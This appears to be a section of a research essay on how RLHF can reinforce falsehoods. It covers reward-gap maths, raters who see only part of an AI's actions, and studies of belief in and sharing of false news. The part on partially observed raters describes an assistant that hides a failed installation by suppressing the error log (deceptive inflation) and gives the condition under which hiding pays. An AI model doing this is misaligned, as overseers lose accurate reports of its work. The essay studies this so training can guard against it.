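Under strong pressure, the average score of a group of answers matters less than the scores of its best members. Shapira and colleagues give a simple case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score much higher. If those few are 5% of corrections and score 3, perhaps because they are unusually tactful, the average still favours agreement by 0.85 points. If 30% of answers agree at the start, that share rises to 37% at a pressure of $b = 1$, but falls to 13% at $b = 2$ and almost to zero by $b = 5$, because the high-scoring corrections become the most common answers.

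Stronger optimization can sometimes favor the truth, but developers can't count on this, because it can also favor a rare, high-reward answer that is bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The third has the highest reward, mostly because of a quality unrelated to whether the answer is acceptable. Reward and real quality are positively correlated across the starting model's answers, so the reward looks trustworthy, but strong optimization still leads the model to give mostly the third answer.

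*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result by calculating how good a trained model's answers would be if its reward model ranked answers wrongly in different places. If the reward model reverses the order of the very best answers, results can look acceptable under weak pressure and then collapse as the pressure grows. If it ranks the top 10% correctly, results soon come close to the best possible, even when it misjudges most of the rest. Raters who are fooled only by the most polished falsehoods may therefore do more damage than raters who often confuse one mediocre answer with another.

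Real training won't follow these curves exactly. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a language model that can match any probabilities the formula gives. Actual training learns only from answers the model produces, so an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably never be reinforced, however high it would score. Under strong pressure, the outcome also depends on unusual answers, for which a reward model's scores mean little. The prediction for weak pressure is more trustworthy because it needs only average scores over ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues measured such averages in public reward models and found that agreement had the higher score on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake.

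### Falsehoods that raters can't catch

The reward gap depends partly on whether raters notice that an answer is false. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what an AI has done. These raters form a reasonable belief about what probably happened and reward the AI accordingly. RLHF then favours whatever looks best given what the raters can see.

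In their main example, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater reads a log of the results. The second installation may fail. If the log shows the failure, the rater deducts 5 points. The assistant can also suppress the error message, which leaves a log that looks as if it never attempted the second installation. The rater would deduct nothing for a skipped installation, but $5 + r$ points for a hidden failure, where $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding it. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability $s$, the average deduction is $s(5+r)$. Hiding the error therefore pays whenever

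$$s < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If raters dislike a hidden failure twice as much as an open one, they have to suspect a cover-up at least half the time for the AI to get better ratings by being honest. If they dislike it four times as much, suspecting one 25% of the time is enough. Lang and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant on a simulated rater's choices, and it switched from hiding errors to reporting them at the level of suspicion the formula predicts.

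Too much suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. Suppose the second installation will probably fail, so the assistant should leave it alone. A very suspicious rater may see the log of an assistant that sensibly did nothing and think it is covering something up. RLHF then favours attempting the installation openly to show there is nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if training on a partial view leads to worse behavior than training on the full facts would, at least one of the two must be present.

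A chatbot's raters can cause overjustification too. If they are suspicious of unsupported claims, they will reward answers padded with evidence the user doesn't need.

The rater of an answer about sugar sees the whole answer and lacks only the knowledge to judge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to this situation. Its example is a rater who can read an attempted mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The reward then depends on how correct the rater believes the proof is.

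A simple extension of these models, which none of the papers makes in this form, connects checking to the reward gap. Think of a falsehood's gap as its appeal minus the cost of discovery:

$$\Delta = \text{appeal} - (\text{chance that the rater catches it}) \times (\text{penalty})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a falsehood's appeal adds 0.5 points to an answer's rating and getting caught subtracts 2. If raters catch the falsehood 10% of the time, the gap is +0.3. If they catch it 40% of the time, the gap is −0.3. If the falsehood starts in 20% of answers, strong training at $b = 10$ would raise its share to 83% in the first case and lower it to about 1% in the second. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related condition for AI agents, that deception stops benefiting an agent once the expected penalty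 exceeds the advantage of looking better than it is.

The subtraction overstates the effect of the penalty, however. In a comparison, a rater who catches a falsehood can only choose the other answer. If the falsehood has an appeal of 0.5, raters who miss it prefer the answer containing it 62% of the time. If 10% of raters catch it and all vote against it, that answer still wins 56% of comparisons, however strongly those raters disapprove. About one rater in five has to catch this falsehood before it starts to lose, so getting raters to check more often may help more than telling them to punish errors severely.

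The chance of discovery also changes during training. In answers about sugar, a wrong date for a famous study is easier to expose than a vague claim about brain chemistry. Falsehoods that are easy to expose lose comparisons and become rarer, as the grovelling answers did, so those that remain are harder to catch. Raters who catch 40% of a model's falsehoods at the start may catch a far smaller share later, even if they work just as carefully.

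Unlike the other candidate weaknesses, being hard to check gives raters no reason to like a claim. But it helps a falsehood keep the appeal it gets from agreement, confidence or alarm. An AI may therefore learn a mildly flattering claim that nobody can verify sooner than a thrilling one that a quick search would refute.

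## Experiments on which claims people judge true

Psychologists have rarely measured a falsehood's appeal, or the chance that a rater catches it, in a form that fits the reward-gap formula. But their many experiments on whether people judge claims true show roughly how strong some of the weaknesses are compared with people's ability to recognise the truth.

### True and false headlines

Much of the evidence concerns news. Researchers show people a mix of true and false headlines, often laid out like a Facebook post, and ask how accurate each one is. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles reporting such experiments, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

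Researchers calculated two measures from people's ratings of how accurate headlines were. Discernment is the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. Skepticism bias is how far true headlines fall short of the highest score, on average, minus how far false ones rise above the lowest. Suppose people rate true headlines 0.60 on average and false ones 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. Discernment is then 0.24. The errors are 0.40 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, so the skepticism bias is 0.04, meaning people err slightly more by doubting true headlines than by believing false ones.

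The studies used different rating scales, so Pfänder and Altay converted the results to Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Discernment was 1.12 and skepticism bias was 0.32. Discernment was positive in 298 of 303 estimates, but skepticism bias in only 203. Where the researchers had individual ratings, 80% of participants rated true headlines higher than false ones on average.

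This skepticism depends on which headlines researchers choose, so it supports Mercier's claim that people reject too much accurate information less than it first seems to. Nearly all the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which probably pick stories that already look doubtful. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment and erred towards believing false headlines.

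Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found no overall bias towards calling headlines true or calling them false. They combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments. People were right about 68% of the time, and almost equally often for true and false headlines. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, told true from false considerably better than people recruited through Lucid, a survey platform. The choice of raters could therefore affect which falsehoods a reward model learns to favour.

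In RLHF, a rater's general skepticism matters less than their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A rater who finds every claim slightly less credible marks both answers down equally, so the gap in reward between them stays the same. Skepticism could matter if one answer makes a definite claim and the other avoids making any, because a skeptical rater might prefer the evasive answer.

### Welcome and unwelcome claims

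In 31 of the samples that Pfänder and Altay pooled, researchers compared headlines that suited a participant's politics with headlines that suited the other side. People told true from false about equally well in both cases, but they gave headlines that suited the other side lower ratings, whether or not they were true. The skepticism bias was 0.58 for those headlines and −0.20 for headlines that suited the participant's own politics.

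For welcome headlines, the 95% confidence interval for skepticism bias ran from −0.42 to 0.01. A negative bias would mean that people were gullible about news they liked, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence was not quite strong enough to rule out no bias. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of their opponents' news but not too trusting of their own side's.

If people check headlines for plausibility, that would explain why they believe unwelcome ones less often, though even a welcome headline may seem too far-fetched to believe. Sultan and colleagues suggest that people also want to think well of their own party. They add that welcome news may be more familiar, in which case familiarity explains part of the political effect.

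The difference of 0.78 is better supported than the conclusion that people aren't gullible. The studies had no politically neutral headlines for comparison, and the zero point of the bias depends on which headlines researchers use. With the automatically collected headlines, which people tended to believe too readily, participants might well have been clearly gullible about welcome news.

Whether raters doubt an unwelcome truth or believe a welcome falsehood, the welcome answer gains the same kind of advantage, so the distinction makes no difference to a reward model. Pfänder and Altay don't estimate the size of that advantage, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Skepticism bias adds together the shifts in the ratings of true and false headlines, so a difference of 0.78 means that each kind is rated about 0.39 standard deviations lower when it is unwelcome. False headlines are rated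 about 1.12 lower than true ones. A true but unwelcome headline should therefore still be rated about 0.73 higher than a false but welcome one. Agreement would outweigh truth only for claims on which people's discernment was below about 0.39.

Sultan and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to answer "true" when a headline matched their politics, but that this match had no clear effect on their ability to tell true from false. People who did well on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong were better at judging headlines. They were also slightly more influenced by their politics, though some large studies have not found this effect. People with more years of education were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

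### Warnings of danger

People tend to believe claims about dangers more readily than claims about benefits, which could lead raters to approve false alarms even when they have no opinion to protect. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compare this bias to a smoke detector, which manufacturers allow to go off at burnt toast so that it won't miss a fire. They argue that when a claim promises a benefit, neither wrongly believing it nor wrongly rejecting it is consistently the worse mistake.

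Two studies tested whether people believe claims about dangers more readily than claims about benefits. They used ten facts, each written in two versions, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. Each participant saw only one version of any fact, mixed with unrelated statements, and rated how true it was from 1 to 7. In Study 1, 202 unpaid volunteers gave the danger versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34 (d = 0.55). Study 2 repeated the experiment with 977 people and found almost the same difference, 4.59 against 4.16 (d = 0.58). People who saw the world as dangerous showed the bias slightly more.

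Benjamin Hilbig had found the effect earlier in Germany, in *Sad, thus true* (2009). One of his negative statements was that 20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years, and the positive version was that 80% last ten years or longer. The two are equivalent, but people more often judged negative versions true, with effect sizes between 0.60 and 0.82. Fessler and colleagues point out that such pairs can differ in what they imply. A speaker seems to be warning people by citing the 20% and encouraging them by citing the 80%.

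A later attempt to repeat Hilbig's result with new statements found the opposite. In *Less Than I Expected and oh so True*, Jaffé and Greifeneder gave 182 students eight true statistics about the health and well-being of German-speaking women. The students judged 56% of the positive versions true and 50% of the negative ones (d = 0.33 in favour of good news). They noticed that negative statements were judged true more often when the bad news was milder than people expected. Jaffé and Greifeneder then lowered the percentages in the negative versions to below what another group of students had guessed, and raised those in the positive versions correspondingly. This time, 114 new participants showed Hilbig's bias, judging 55% of the negative statements true and 43% of the positive ones.

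A further experiment changed the percentages separately. People judged 57% of negative statements true when the figure was lower than expected, and 45% when it was higher. For positive statements, the direction made no difference. This looks more like relief that things aren't so bad than a readiness to believe the worst. It also suggests that a false alarm has to be moderate to convince people. For example, a parent might believe that sugar makes children excitable but not that it causes lasting brain damage.

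Distance and wording seem to matter too. Jaffé and Greifeneder, in *Negative Is True Here and Now, But Not So Much There*, found that statements about people's own country tended to be more believable in negative form, and statements about faraway countries in positive form. Kern (2022), in *Negated and thus true*, reports another of their studies, in which the word "not" made statements especially believable. People are more willing to believe that 61% of women are "not satisfied" with their appearance than that 61% are "unsatisfied". "Not satisfied" also covers women who are partly satisfied, so some of the bias may be a reasonable response to a looser claim.

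All these experiments reworded true or realistic statistics. *Political Orientation Predicts Credulity Regarding Putative Hazards* (Fessler, Pisor and Holbrook, 2017) is closer to the problem of AI falsehoods because 14 of its 16 statements were false, such as the claim that kale absorbs a toxic metal from the soil. In a first sample of 472 Americans, people believed claims about dangers only slightly more than claims about benefits, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second sample of 476, the difference was clear. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* (Samore, Fessler and colleagues, 2018) used the same statements and found the same bias in two more American samples, of 449 and 436 people. In all four samples, conservatives showed the bias more than liberals did.

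Three of the four results are clear, but they all depend on one short list of statements. The researchers also multiplied each belief rating by how large the participant thought the danger or benefit was, so a danger that seemed bigger would score higher even if people didn't believe it any more strongly.

The evidence suggests that people are somewhat more likely to believe warnings than other claims, with exceptions that nobody can yet predict well. The false answer about sugar may have a larger advantage than most warnings, because the true answer tells the parent that something is safe. Fessler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people believed reports that a product was dangerous more readily than reports that it was safe. They also cite work showing that people judge someone who warns of a threat to be more competent, so a rater might approve of an alarming answer even without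 being sure it is true.

### Repetition and easy reading

There is much more evidence for the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it. In a typical experiment, people first read a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later judge some of those statements along with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, they estimated the effect at 0.37 (in a measure very close to Cohen's d). Once they allowed for other differences between studies, the effect was no smaller for false statements than for true ones.

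Repeated statements seem truer, and the usual explanation is that they are easier to process and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, text printed in a more readable colour contrast also seems truer. A language model that writes clear, simple sentences could make its claims, both false and true, more believable in the same way.

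Repeating a false statement can make people more likely to believe it, even when they should know it is false. One experiment in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* used false statements from a set classed as known. People judged 15% of them true when they were new and 25% when they had seen them before. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found the effect each time. Overall, participants gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times, and belief kept rising with the number of repetitions.

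The effect is weaker in two situations that resemble a rater's work. Ye and colleagues put it at only 0.17 for headlines, perhaps because people read news more warily than trivia. It was 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when people had judged the truth of a statement at their first encounter with it. This second result offers limited reassurance about AI training, because a rater who has heard for years that sugar makes children hyperactive probably never assessed the claim when it was new. Every one of these experiments asks for a truth judgment after the first encounter, and the effect still appears. Warning people just before that later judgment that some statements were false made no detectable difference.

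Sultan and colleagues found an even stronger link with familiarity in headline studies. The coefficient was 1.03 for a headline's familiarity and 0.29 for its agreement with the person's politics. But only six of their studies asked about familiarity, and they relied on people's own reports. People may be more inclined to say they have seen a headline before if they think it sounds true.

Familiar misconceptions have another advantage in RLHF. People often repeat them in writing, so the starting model is likely to state them fairly often too. The same repetition makes them sound right to raters. Both their starting frequency and the reward gap therefore favour them, which makes them strong candidates for becoming more common early in training.

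### Confidence, detail and technical language

Jurors, like raters, often have to judge testimony they can't check. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors believed a confident witness more until they learned that the witness had made a mistake. They then gave more credence to a witness who had been less sure about the mistaken point. Confidence therefore helps a false answer only as long as the rater misses the error, and a rater who compares two chatbot answers without looking anything up will seldom find it.

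Irrelevant detail can also make a claim more believable. In experiments that Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989, mock jurors found an eyewitness more convincing when the testimony included trivial details, such as exactly what a customer had bought. The jurors may have reasoned that someone who remembered the shopping would also remember the culprit. That reasoning is sensible for a human witness, who has to recall the details from memory, but not for a language model, which can make them up.

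Technical language may hide a bad argument. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added an irrelevant sentence about the brain to some of them. Non-experts, including students taking a neuroscience course, found the explanations with the extra sentence more satisfying, especially the bad ones, but experts did not. The false answer about sugar uses the same device when it mentions "a child's developing brain". Education doesn't reliably protect people from this. Sultan and colleagues cite research in which objective-sounding language and official-looking websites swayed even professors.

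These experiments show that each cue can matter, but they don't show how the cues rank against agreement or repetition, because they measured satisfaction with an explanation or trust in a witness, not belief in a single claim. Those measures are closer to approval than most measures used in research on belief, since a rater, like any reader, can be satisfied by an explanation without having checked whether any of it is true.

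### From headlines to AI answers

Some of these effect sizes can be converted into rough reward gaps by assuming that a rater always picks whichever answer seems truer and that impressions of each answer are normally distributed. An answer with an average advantage of $d$ is then chosen in a share $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ of comparisons, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that share into a reward gap.

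| What has the advantage | Effect size | Comparisons won | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline over false | 1.12 | 79% | 1.30 |
| Danger framing over benefit framing (Fessler and colleagues, Study 2) | 0.58 | 66% | 0.66 |
| Politically welcome headline over unwelcome | about 0.39 | 61% | 0.44 |
| Repeated statement over new | 0.37 | 60% | 0.42 |
| Repeated headline over new | 0.17 | 55% | 0.19 |

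The figures are probably too high for a choice between two single claims, because many of the studies averaged several ratings from each person, which reduces noise. Real raters also care about many things besides truth. The row on danger deserves the least weight, because Jaffé and Greifeneder found the opposite effect with different statements.

Truth has the largest advantage in the table, about twice that of any weakness. If raters judged AI answers as well as people judge headlines, training would mostly favour the truth, and a falsehood would need several appealing features to overcome that advantage. But if raters couldn't tell a particular falsehood from the truth, even the smallest advantage would be enough for training to favour the falsehood. A reward gap of 0.19 would raise a falsehood from 20% of answers to 63% under strong optimization ($b = 10$).

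Research on lying suggests how much harder the task could become. People usually tell lies from truths with 54% accuracy, compared with 68% for true and false headlines. They also lean the other way, toward belief. In an experiment described in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, participants judged about 60% of messages to be true. Pfänder and Altay attribute the difference in accuracy to the available cues. The signs people look for in a liar are mostly useless, whereas false news tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news and often comes from outlets that people rightly distrust.

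An accuracy of 54% corresponds to a discernment of about 0.2, well below the effect of political agreement, which is about 0.39. People should therefore judge a politically agreeable falsehood true more often than a disagreeable truth if AI errors are as hard to detect as lies, but less often if they are as easy to detect as fact-checked headlines.

AI errors are probably harder to spot than false news headlines and easier to spot than lies, though closer to lies when the rater doesn't know the subject. They need not sound sensational, and they don't come from an outlet known to be unreliable. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see the source, although Pfänder and Altay found no clear benefit. Raters can't use the source to choose between two answers from the same model. They can still use their own knowledge, so they should catch an error about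 a familiar topic more easily than one about a rare disease.

All participants in the headline studies had to rate each headline's accuracy, and Pfänder and Altay note that this alone may have made them pay more attention to accuracy. A rater of AI answers decides which answer is better, and a user who taps a thumbs-up may not be thinking about accuracy at all. Discernment could therefore be lower in ordinary feedback than in any of these experiments, even for equally obvious falsehoods.

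Finally, a headline makes one claim, while a chatbot's answer may make ten, of which nine are true. If a rater's impression of the answer is the average of their impressions of its claims, a false claim that would lower their impression of a headline by 1.12 standard deviations lowers their impression of the whole answer by only about 0.11. A welcome conclusion or a confident tone, by contrast, affects their impression of the entire answer. Some raters will reject an answer for one glaring mistake if they notice it.

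A coherent text may also make a false claim harder to set aside. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein gave people connected stories containing true and false statements, and told them which were false. People still misremembered false statements as true, and the false statements still affected their judgments, whether or not the researchers distracted them. Raters aren't told which statements are false, and they would have even less reason to single out the false sentence about sugar if it appeared among nine accurate ones about diet and sleep.

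## What people retell and share

People often repeat a story without deciding whether it is true. Researchers who study rumours, folklore and online news therefore look at what people choose to read, what they remember and what they pass on. Gossip, disgust and outrage matter more in this research than in experiments on belief. If raters reward the same kinds of content, a model trained on their approval might learn lurid falsehoods early, including ones the raters doubt.

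### How stories change in retelling

A transmission chain is a laboratory version of the telephone game. One person reads a short story and rewrites it, a second person reads only that version and rewrites it for a third, and researchers count how many of the original details remain at each step. Suppose a parent's account of a birthday party mentions the cake, the fine weather and a child who was sick on the carpet. If the last version usually includes the illness but not the weather, the illness is easier to remember or more tempting to repeat.

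Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to read and what to repeat. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews the evidence on content biases when people choose to receive a story, when they remember and retell it, and when they choose to pass it on. Eriksson and Coultas distinguished these three phases in 2014.

People notice emotional material faster than neutral material, especially if it is threatening or disgusting. When Eriksson and Coultas showed participants the headlines of urban legends, the participants more often chose to read the disgusting ones. But people may notice a danger quickly in order to avoid it, and few experiments have tested which stories they then choose to read. In one that did, legends about threats attracted no more readers than legends about social relationships.

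Much more research deals with memory. People remember emotionally arousing material well, and they generally recall bad events better than good ones. In a 2017 chain experiment, Bebbington and colleagues found that people also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively as they retold them. Social information outlasts facts about the physical world. People also remember slightly impossible ideas well, such as a ghost, which is like a person in most ways but can pass through walls. They recall such ideas best when a few appear among many ordinary ones.

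What people pass on depends heavily on the audience. Lyons and Kashima found in 2006 that stories drifted towards stereotypes only when participants were communicating with someone, perhaps because familiar patterns are easier to get across. Fay and colleagues (2021) found that people favoured negative content when no listener was present, but not when face to face with one, possibly because bad news can make a poor impression. In another experiment, people preferred to tell strangers positive stories and save negative ones for friends.

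Stubbersfield suggests that biases towards threats and negative content work mainly through attention and memory, while biases towards stereotypes and good news work mainly when people choose what to pass on. But most of the experiments behind this suggestion used different stories for different phases, so the stories themselves could explain part of the pattern.

### The same stories in two tasks

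Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, avoided that problem by giving the same stories to people who retold them and to people who only decided whether to share them. The three stories, each five or six sentences long, tested negative content, threats and disgust. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. The disgust story described a disease outbreak in a fictional American hospital. In one version, people caught the disease through contact with faeces in the hospital's toilets, and in the neutral version they caught it by touching one another.

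For the retelling task, Acerbi recruited 1,080 people in the UK and ran 120 chains of three people for each story, with half the chains using each version. Participants read the text and then rewrote it on a new screen as if they were telling it to a friend. Coders checked each text for nine to eleven pieces of information from the original.

Another 1,200 people took part in the sharing task. Each saw all three stories, in randomly chosen versions, and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and the other half sharing with friends on their favourite social media.

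| Detail added to the story | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More information survived | Odds of sharing 1.9 times as high | Odds 1.8 times as high |
| Threat | More information survived | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgust | No clear difference | Odds 0.7 times as high | No clear difference |

Only negative content had an advantage in both tasks. The threat helped the story survive retelling but did not clearly make people more willing to share it. Judging by the reported statistics, the threat might have slightly lowered the odds of anonymous sharing or raised them by up to 80%, almost as much as the negative detail did.

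The disgust result is surprising, because Eriksson and Coultas had found an advantage for disgust in all three phases. A later study found that Americans preferred to share disgusting stories but Indians did not. Acerbi points out that both versions of the hospital story described a risk of infection, so the neutral one may have been gripping as well. With only one story for each kind of content, it is hard to separate the effect of disgust from the effect of this particular story about faeces in a hospital toilet.

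Acerbi ran each experiment twice and combined the results. When the runs are counted separately, the more striking version did better in four of six retelling comparisons but only two of twelve sharing comparisons. Acerbi suggests that content may bias sharing less than retelling because sharing requires no memory. This count is a crude test, since a yes-or-no answer about sharing gives less information than the list of ten details used for retelling. Participants also only imagined sharing the stories, and they said yes only 27% of the time in the anonymous condition and 18% with friends.

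### How false news spreads

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, where a cascade is a tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. The cascades spread stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

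After allowing for the original tweeter's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Popular accounts don't explain the difference, because people who spread false stories had fewer followers than people who spread true ones. Automated accounts don't explain it either, because they sped up true and false stories about equally. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found a similar difference in speed in Chile, where false content took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six.

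*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) reanalysed the Twitter data and found that almost all the differences in shape between true and false cascades came from false cascades being larger. These differences include how far a story passes from person to person through long chains rather than going out from a few big accounts. If one true and one false story each reached 100 people, nobody could tell from the pattern of retweets which was which (Stanford University, 2021). The remaining difference is that false stories were more infectious, meaning that each person who saw one was more likely to pass it on.

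A simple calculation shows how much difference that can make. Suppose that everyone who shares a true story leads, on average, to 0.5 further shares, and that a false story is 70% more infectious, so that the figure is 0.85. If $R$ is the average number of further shares, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

This gives 2 shares for the true story and 6.7 for the false one. Ten steps along the chain, the expected number of shares is 0.001 for the true story and 0.2 for the false one, about 200 times as many. The figures for reach and depth therefore greatly exaggerate how much more any individual wanted to share the falsehood. A rater makes a single choice, so the 70% is the more relevant number. Strong optimization can also turn a small preference into a large one, but through a different mechanism.

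Even the 70% may not measure a preference for falsehood. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and they usually check a true story only if it looks doubtful. *A Kernel of Truth* (2020), which used the same data, found that true rumours made up only 14% of cascades with at least 25 users. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this selection bias by having three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. However, an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours averaged more shares than false ones.

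Platforms also don't show who passed a story to whom, so researchers have to reconstruct its path. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) found that the method of reconstruction changed which users looked influential. Claims about individual retweets are probably safer than claims about chains of them. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analysed retweets one at a time and still found more of them for false rumours after controlling for cascade size.

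False news can spread well and still be a small part of what people see. Only 4% of the cascades in the Twitter data reached 25 users. Among 60 million political tweets from the 2017 French presidential election, *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found 4,888 shares of links to known false stories, about one tweet in 12,000. The list of false stories came from the newspaper *Le Monde* and may have missed many. The share was much higher in the United States in 2016. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* classed 25% of tweets that linked to news outlets as false or extremely biased news. This fell to 12% after adjustment for how much each user tweeted, so a very active minority posted much of it.

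A small group of enthusiasts can fill a social network with a story that most people would ignore. Their influence on a reward model depends on how many of the ratings come from them. If a developer recruits raters broadly and limits how many comparisons each one makes, the enthusiasts' tastes will count for little. Feedback from users offers less protection, because a few people may rate responses much more often than everyone else.

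### Novelty, gossip and outrage

Vosoughi and colleagues thought false stories might spread because they were new. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of each rumour with those of tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

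Later work gives reason for that caution. According to PsyPost's *What drives us to share info*, Jacob Goebel and colleagues noticed that research on novelty had not considered whether information fitted people's beliefs. When they included this, it mattered more to sharing than surprise did. A new story that supports an old opinion has both advantages. The claim that sweet manufacturers hid evidence about hyperactivity would be news to most parents but would appeal most to those who already blamed sugar.

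In *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, Acerbi (2019) studied what false news contains, using 260 articles from 26 websites known for publishing hoaxes. Half of the articles described gossip-like dealings between people, and 48% featured somebody famous, usually a politician. Threats appeared in 28%, sexual material in 17%, disgusting details in 15% and slightly counterintuitive ideas in 13%. Negative articles made up 49% of the sample and positive ones 9%.

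Without a matching sample of true news, these figures don't show that false news contains more of such material. Ordinary newspapers are also full of politicians and disasters. According to Acerbi, false news might contain more because its writers don't have to stick to the facts and can give stories whatever features readers like. They need not do so deliberately, since websites with dull hoaxes get few visitors and tend to close. RLHF selects among a model's answers in much the same way.

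Outrage is a mixture of anger and disgust at something that seems morally wrong. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, studied more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. Links from unreliable news sources drew more angry reactions than links from trustworthy ones, and posts that provoked outrage got more shares from both kinds of source. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) connects anger with the spread of false news on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

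These are correlations, and a widely shared tweet has more chances of getting an angry reply. McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had judged true or false. In one, 730 people said how likely they were to share each headline. They were more willing to share the ones that provoked more outrage, and about equally willing to share true and false ones. In the other, 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy. They could tell true headlines from false ones, and outrage had no clear effect on how well they did so.

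This comes close to separating a story's appeal from its credibility, but the estimate of outrage's effect on discernment was very imprecise. Its interval ran from −0.38 to 0.68, while the overall difference in accuracy ratings between true and false headlines was 0.65. Outrage could have considerably helped or hindered people's judgment without the experiment detecting it.

### Sharing without believing

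People in one experiment were as willing to share false headlines as true ones, while people in another could tell the two apart. Many people who share a false story may therefore have been able to doubt it. Some share a story without considering whether it is true. On Facebook, links that drew more angry reactions were also shared more by people who hadn't opened them. McLoughlin and colleagues saw similar results for other emotional reactions, so the pattern isn't specific to outrage.

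A story can also be worth sharing because it would matter a lot if it were true. Researchers call such stories "interesting if true". Suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance that sweet manufacturers hid evidence, but would find this, if true, 20 times as interesting as a dull fact about sugar. Even after the parent discounts it for being unlikely, the rumour is twice as interesting as the fact. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people caught sharing an outrageous falsehood can make a similar excuse by saying they only meant it was outrageous if true.

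In *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms*, Mermelstein and German (2021) had people rate ordinary statements, such as one about a cat that liked to play with toys, and impossible ones, such as one about a cactus that liked to sing. Participants found the impossible statements less believable but more interesting, and were more likely to pass them on. Mermelstein and German think people repeat such ideas partly to find out what others make of them. A phrase like "I read somewhere that" lets people do this without vouching for the claim.

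People may also share a claim to look knowledgeable. In another experiment, participants rated true statements and pseudoscientific ones, such as the claim that people can learn a language in their sleep. Their willingness to repeat a statement depended partly on how knowledgeable they thought it would make them seem. Sharing can also express loyalty to a group or a moral position, and a false story may do that just as well as a true one.

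Nearly all of these motives involve other people. The exception is interest, which a reader can feel alone.

### What carries over to a rater

A paid rater doesn't choose which answers to read, so a falsehood gains little from being eye-catching. It also gains little from being memorable while both answers are on the screen. Memory might still matter a little if the answers are long, because a rater who has just finished the second may rely on whatever stood out in the first. But most comparisons don't involve choosing what to read or recalling it later, the two phases in which threats have their clearest advantage.

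Choosing whether to pass something on looks more like rating, since both require a decision about a finished text. But a rater isn't trying to amuse friends or impress a group, and nobody will ask them where they heard that sweet manufacturers hid the evidence. Raters also have a more direct reason to penalise unlikely claims, because they have to pick the more helpful and honest answer, while someone who shares a doubtful rumour can leave others to decide whether it is true. Training directly on shares or other signs of audience engagement would bring the social motives back.

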